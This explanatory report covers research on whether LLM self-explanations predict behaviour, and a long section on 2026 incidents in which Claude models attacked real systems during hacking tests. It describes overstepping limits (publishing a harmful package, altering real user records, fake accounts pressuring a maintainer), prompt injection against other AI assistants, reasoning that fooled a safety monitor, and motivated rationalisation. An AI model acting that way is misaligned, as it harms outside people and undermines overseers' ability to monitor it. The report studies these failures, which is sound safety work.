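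*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations help both people and models make such predictions, but that how much they help depends on how researchers construct the changed cases. Explanations also made people more confident.

That confidence could be a problem when the explanation is misleading. In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and 6–9% for the leading ones. When predicting someone's income, explanations were most misleading about the effects of education and occupation, while changes in sex, race or age made little difference, so the errors did not look like attempts to hide prejudice. A model may just have difficulty describing how it weighs the factors that matter most.

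A high average score is reassuring about ordinary decisions, but an overseer can learn little from it about rare ones. A system that behaved honestly except when it could tamper undetected might explain its ordinary decisions very well. To test for tampering, the overseer would have to include cases where tampering becomes easier, safer or unnecessary, and check whether the system's explanations predict what it does.

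### Moral reasons

One of the misleading explanations came from GPT-5.2, which had to decide whether a vehicle should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle would have given the same answer both times, so the sex of the victims seems to have mattered. The researchers took only one answer to each version, so the reversal could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

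Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) write in *Nature* that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, a general difficulty they call the facsimile problem. They distinguish moral performance, producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, producing such outputs because of morally relevant considerations. The distinction matters because a model that only imitates good reasoning might fail in an unfamiliar case. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors works, gives the example of using a model to decide who should receive organ transplants. Haas and colleagues recommend tests meant to expose imitation as well as tests that look for competence.

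*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, March 2026) compared what 13 models said about six moral dilemmas with what they chose. The researchers classified the answers using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for people. The models' justifications broadly matched their choices, but some models used the language of the highest stages while choosing actions that the researchers associated with lower ones. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B.

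The mismatch is weaker evidence of false reasons than it may appear, because it depends partly on how the researchers assigned stages to actions. Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and people at different stages can choose the same action. One person might refuse to steal a drug out of fear of prison and another out of respect for the law. A finding that models gave nearly the same kind of justification for every dilemma is more worrying, because it suggests that the language comes from training and not from the details of each dilemma.

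Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reached a more favourable conclusion in June. They reused a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good answer should cover. Earlier researchers had asked models to discuss each dilemma freely, and the answers missed many of these points. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write the list, as the philosophers had done. The lists from three leading models covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points, whereas their free answers had scored 68–72%. The models also raised many considerations that the philosophers had left out.

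Zhu and Lazar make a good case that earlier tests underestimated what models know about moral problems. But even a small, 3-billion-parameter model covered 81% of the philosophers' points, while its free answers scored only 54%. A model can know which considerations are relevant without deciding because of them, and an imitation of moral reasoning could do well at listing considerations. The results therefore do not conflict with the facsimile problem.

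Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, compared models' reasoning before a moral decision with their justifications afterwards. For every model the researchers could compare, the two used different types of argument on at least 20% of the dilemmas. For example, a model might reason from the consequences and then justify its choice by a rule. Some of this difference may come from the single AI judge that classified the arguments. When asked critical questions, models defended their original reasoning better than their later justifications. This suggests that an overseer should ask to see the original reasoning, though a good defence does not prove that an argument caused the decision.

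*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests whether moral considerations affect what models do by changing the circumstances in which they act. In one scenario, an AI agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for a legal review, but waiting may let the leak spread. The researchers wrote five versions with the same facts in different words, and made the leak more serious in five steps. They ran each combination 100 times. Rewording should not affect the agent's decisions. Making the leak more serious may change the agent's decision, but the decision should not change back as the leak gets worse.

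None of the nine models met the researchers' standards in all three scenarios. When the level of seriousness was held fixed, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models may not yet be the kind of thing that can be aligned. That seems too strong, because 99 points was the largest shift they found, and they chose dilemmas in which both options were defensible and a small influence could change the choice. But the results do show that some models are far from robust optimality.

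Anyone who infers intentions from behaviour needs to know how much the behaviour varies with changes that shouldn't matter. Suppose an agent tampers with a test in 60% of runs, but in only 20% when it is sure of passing anyway. The drop is good evidence that the agent tampered in order to pass if harmless rewording moves the rate only between 55% and 65%, but very weak evidence if rewording moves it between 10% and 90%. Investigators who replay recorded runs with details changed, as some did after the incidents of 2026, need to make the same comparison.

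## Why Claude models attacked real targets in 2026 security tests

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill, testers hide secret text called a flag inside a practice network. An AI model passes if it breaks in and submits the flag. The score is an outcome check, because the right flag earns full marks however the model got it. In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models looked for flags in systems belonging to real companies and people outside the exercise. Investigators had records of these runs, so they could apply several tests of an agent's reasons to the same conduct.

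### Two sets of events

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope.

| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
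| Mythos 5 | It planned to publish a harmful software package that its fictional target would install | Published the package in a real public library, then used login details leaked by one of the 15 outside systems that installed it |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into a neighbouring system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
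| Opus 4.7 | It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded and altered user records |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into an outside system and collected login details |

Opus 4.7 made the same mistake in four runs, so the four incidents cover seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

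The other set of events took place in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

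*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the worst of these runs for the institute. Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to an open-source project, created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the maintainer refused twice and the session ran out of time. The institute found no real-world harm. It shared transcripts and discussed findings with Anthropic, but the two published separate reports on October 23.

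### What Mythos 5 wrote about the internet

On July 30, Anthropic described the first three of its own incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that the internet was part of the simulation, and the company concluded that they attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was what the models said they believed.

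Even Mythos 5's chain of thought fits the first explanation badly. When the model reached the public software library, it wrote that the site's defences smelled "like the REAL internet". One step later it wrote that uploading a harmful package to the real library would not be okay, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise. Five times it responded to signs of a real network by noting that its next step would work either way, but it was not considering a harmful action at any of those times. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

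This reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. When Anthropic later ran the monitor on the transcript, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated everything as simulated. When researchers removed the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%. But hiding the reasoning from a monitor would not always help, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it had caused.

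The chain of thought gives a model's explanation, but it may leave out some of what influenced the model, as the experiments with hints showed.

### Showing the evidence to fresh copies

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic's researchers showed each tool result from its run, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. They did the same for the research model, using results it received while it was trying to work out where it was.

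| Model | Results that fresh copies judged real | Results that the model called real during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
| Internal research model | 66% | 31% |

During the run, Mythos 5 described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not say whether another 27% were real or simulated. Even among the results it classified, it called fewer than 2% real, so the unclassified results do not explain the gap.

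A fresh copy has not spent hours on a plan, but it also lacks information that the original copy was right to consider. Mythos 5 knew that the exercise was fictional, and its instructions had ruled out internet access, so it had some reason to doubt any single sign of a real network. Suppose it started out 99% sure that the network was simulated, and each result was twice as likely on a real network as on a simulated one. After one result, the odds would still be 99 to 2 in favour of a simulation. After ten independent results, they would be about 10 to 1 in favour of a real network, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Mythos 5 could reasonably doubt the first sign, but it should have changed its mind after so much evidence.

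A convincing copy of the whole internet would produce all of these results, so they would not be independent if somebody had built one. The research model settled on the theory that such a copy existed after writing about 50,000 words or word pieces. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays of its deliberation. Almost no result could count against a perfect copy, but the theory was far-fetched to begin with.

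### Asking the model during the run

Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points, asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, and collected several answers at each point. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible real-world effect. Around 180 actions later, about 15% did. When it published the package, the figure was close to zero.

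When a run becomes too long for a model to process, the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. After the second compaction, the share of answers acknowledging a real effect jumped from near zero to about 40%. This suggests that the model's answers depended heavily on how its own notes described the situation.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that no operator would see (27% of answers, compared with 13% of ordinary ones). When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to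 1–2%.

Anthropic argues that at least one of the two contradictory answers cannot be an honest report of what the model believed. That may assume too much, since the model might not have had a settled estimate. But between the two answers, the model received no new evidence about the network, only a question that made its first answer awkward.

The research model admitted bias more readily. When the researchers suggested that it had been biased, all of its answers agreed at least in part, and 28% also concluded that the internet was real. A general question about what was going on often got a different answer from a pointed one about the internet, so a single percentage is not a reliable measure of belief.

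### Replaying the run with different evidence

In resampling, researchers restart the model from a point in the recorded run, often after editing what it has seen, and check whether it acts differently. This avoids relying on the model's explanation of its own behavior.

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan and added signs that the network was real, such as genuine security certificates. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of them, as before. If Mythos 5 had been acting only because it thought the target was simulated, this doubt should have made it more cautious.

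When a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, however, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it. These results are consistent with a model that goes ahead as long as the evidence leaves room to argue that the target might be fake.

A reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task worked best when it was the last thing Mythos 5 read:

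| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. A few turns of the model's own work were often enough to override a clear instruction.

Replays also showed that it was partly luck that the research model had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic restarted the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never stopped when the company name was fictitious, so recognising the company did matter. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If the same reasoning carried over from one decision to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to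 the truth.

When the researchers changed the research model's instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task every time within four turns of losing its target. It seems to have attacked its neighbours partly because it had no accepted way to stop.

Replays also have weaknesses. Another model has to simulate the network's responses, which may be unrealistic. The model being tested restarts with a record of its earlier actions, so it may continue a harmful plan that it would not have started.

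### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 did not claim that its target was simulated. When asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. But 75% of the time it also said it had permission to enter the company's system, apparently because it could reach the system from the exercise network and the names matched. It gave an arrangement between the organisers and a real company as the most likely explanation.

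This account makes a prediction. Further evidence that the company was real should change nothing, while evidence that the model lacked permission should stop it. Anthropic tested both in replays:

| Added to the transcript | Only read public pages or user data | Altered data, tried to bypass a login or scanned the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
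| A notice on the site forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 behaved as one would expect from its stated reason. Mythos 5 justified its actions by saying that its target was simulated, but doubts about the simulation made no clear difference to what it did. The models differ somewhat less than these results suggest, because a notice forbidding access is more explicit than a security certificate, and an explicit statement also stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. It is better to compare each model's responses with one another. Opus 4.7 responded to evidence against its reason before that evidence became conclusive.

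That does not excuse the attack, because Opus 4.7 could have worked out that it had no permission before it downloaded anything. It raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays, but when the researchers asked who had given it permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

### Looking for doubts in the activations

Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. One was the natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text. The other was the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

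When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in similar text. The model referred to a simulation in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the description mentioned a real one.

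The autoencoder also described some of the model's answers to questions as rationalisations. It did so consistently for 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless. Anthropic suggests that a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated and was about to carry on.

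Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, which seems right. The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder would wrongly describe a simulated network as real. The finding is some evidence against the July explanation because it agrees with the results of the follow-up questions, but the main evidence comes from the fresh copies and the replays.

### Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person

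Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when UK AI Security Institute staff first disclosed their incident in August, they were not sure at what point the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. For the October report, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the run just before Mythos 5 submitted its harmful code, using a summary of its earlier work. They replaced the original summary's description of the maintainer as a "persona" with neutral wording. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. A simulator with no internet access produced every response.

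In separate copies of the same situation, the researchers asked the model about the attack instead of letting it continue. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers counted preparing a harmful action as continuing. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate with that section could be from about 3% to 31%.

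The edited summary still contained the model's own list of next steps against the maintainer, so its guidance was conflicting. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that such limits would normally come from the developer's or user's instructions, not from a summary. Even so, a model that says an action would harm a real person and then takes that action in the same circumstances is not acting on its own judgement.

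Other models showed the same inconsistency, but its extent depended on the question asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap remained for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. According to Infobae, that rate fell to 13% when the model's notes included an explicit warning, placed before the attack, that it might harm real people. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

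Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 of the institute's replays, but these started at a later stage than the tests in which the warning succeeded. By then, Mythos 5 had already approached the project with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Both sets of results suggest that evidence about the victim can prevent an attack much more easily than it can stop one already under way.

### Motivated reasoning and momentum

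Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that would let it finish the task acceptably. They listed 15 kinds of argument they judged clearly invalid and counted them in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 34%, it argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the exercise must have a solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, though the year really was 2026.

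Every invalid argument supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than two other findings, because the maintainer was real and a model could have reached the right conclusion with valid arguments. First, Mythos 5 used more of these invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is not a good explanation. Second, it became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as its attack went on, although an AI judge found that the new evidence pointed the other way in 18 of 25 runs and supported this view in only one.

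Anthropic's October explanation emphasizes momentum more. As Infobae describes it, after several steps the model came to treat its approach as sound because of its own progress notes, and it then discounted signs that it was doing harm.

The two explanations are compatible, but momentum cannot explain why the attack began. In Anthropic's replays without the warning, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time. The institute also tested models in 100 new simulated exercises, which opened with notes about failed attempts to find the flag. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside party in 60% of these runs. A strong push to complete the task, with no legitimate way left to do it, seems to have been enough to start an attack.

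Järviniemi and colleagues, who had no access to the details of Mythos 5's training, suggest that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish, whether or not it is true. Anthropic had looked for this in September and found mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's early training episodes and 2.0% of its late ones. If training had consistently rewarded such reasoning, it would probably have become more common. But the mild cases may not be a good guide to the severe one, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

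One likely contributor was Anthropic's decision to leave some tasks it had prepared out of the final training of Mythos 5. These tasks were impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic left them out because there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and because staff found the version without them more useful. In a later comparison, a version trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, while the released model averaged 4.1. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

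### Why newer models did better

In the institute's 100 exercises, most newer Claude models hardly ever completed an attack:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason it gave for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
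| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacking were easier.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two October reports as disagreeing about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. Anthropic had argued in September that training was responsible. Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently credit training, because the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

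Models with the same low attack rate can differ greatly in how often they attack when they don't suspect a test. Suppose a model attacks in 1% of runs overall and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half of the runs, it attacks in 2% of the others. If it suspects one in 98% of runs, it attacks in half of the others. Looking only at runs where the model doesn't mention a test would help, but a model can suspect one without mentioning it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers.

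Scores also vary with the test. In Anthropic's simulated exercises in September, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Those exercises counted more kinds of harm, and an AI auditor tried to provoke harmful actions. Both tests support the conclusion that Mythos 5 was much worse than its successors, but they give very different impressions of how safe the successors are.

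Replaying one model's transcript with another is even less reliable. Researchers choose a transcript because a particular model misbehaved in it, so that model is likely to do badly when they replay it. In the September replays, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time on its own transcript, and Opus 4.7 about 17% of the time on its own, each the lowest rate of the nine models. On the research model's transcript, Mythos 5 held back about 38% of the time and Opus 5 almost never. The gap between 83% and 0–13% in Anthropic's October replays may partly reflect this selection. The exercises that each model began itself are better evidence that Mythos 5 was unusual.

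### What a replay cannot settle

A model in a replay may behave better than it would in ordinary use if it suspects that someone is testing its alignment, but worse if it suspects only that the network is fake, because it thinks nobody can be hurt. In 89% of the institute's exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate is therefore weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet, though its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

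A model that called its target simulated was wrong in the original incidents, which happened on the real internet, but would be right in a replay. Whenever Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in Anthropic's exercises, they first said that the setting was fake. Anthropic cannot tell how much of this was biased reasoning and how much was the models correctly recognizing an imperfect simulation. More realistic simulations would help, but they become harder to build as models get better at noticing flaws.

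Asking the model questions does not avoid the problem, because a question about harm draws attention to harm and may suggest that somebody is testing the model's ethics. The copy that answers is therefore in slightly different circumstances from the copy that continues the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. That would fit their results, but they lacked the training details needed to test it.

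They recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. OpenAI has reported such statements in 0.76% of its models' internal use outside tests, so such a statement is a poor reason to dismiss what the model did next.
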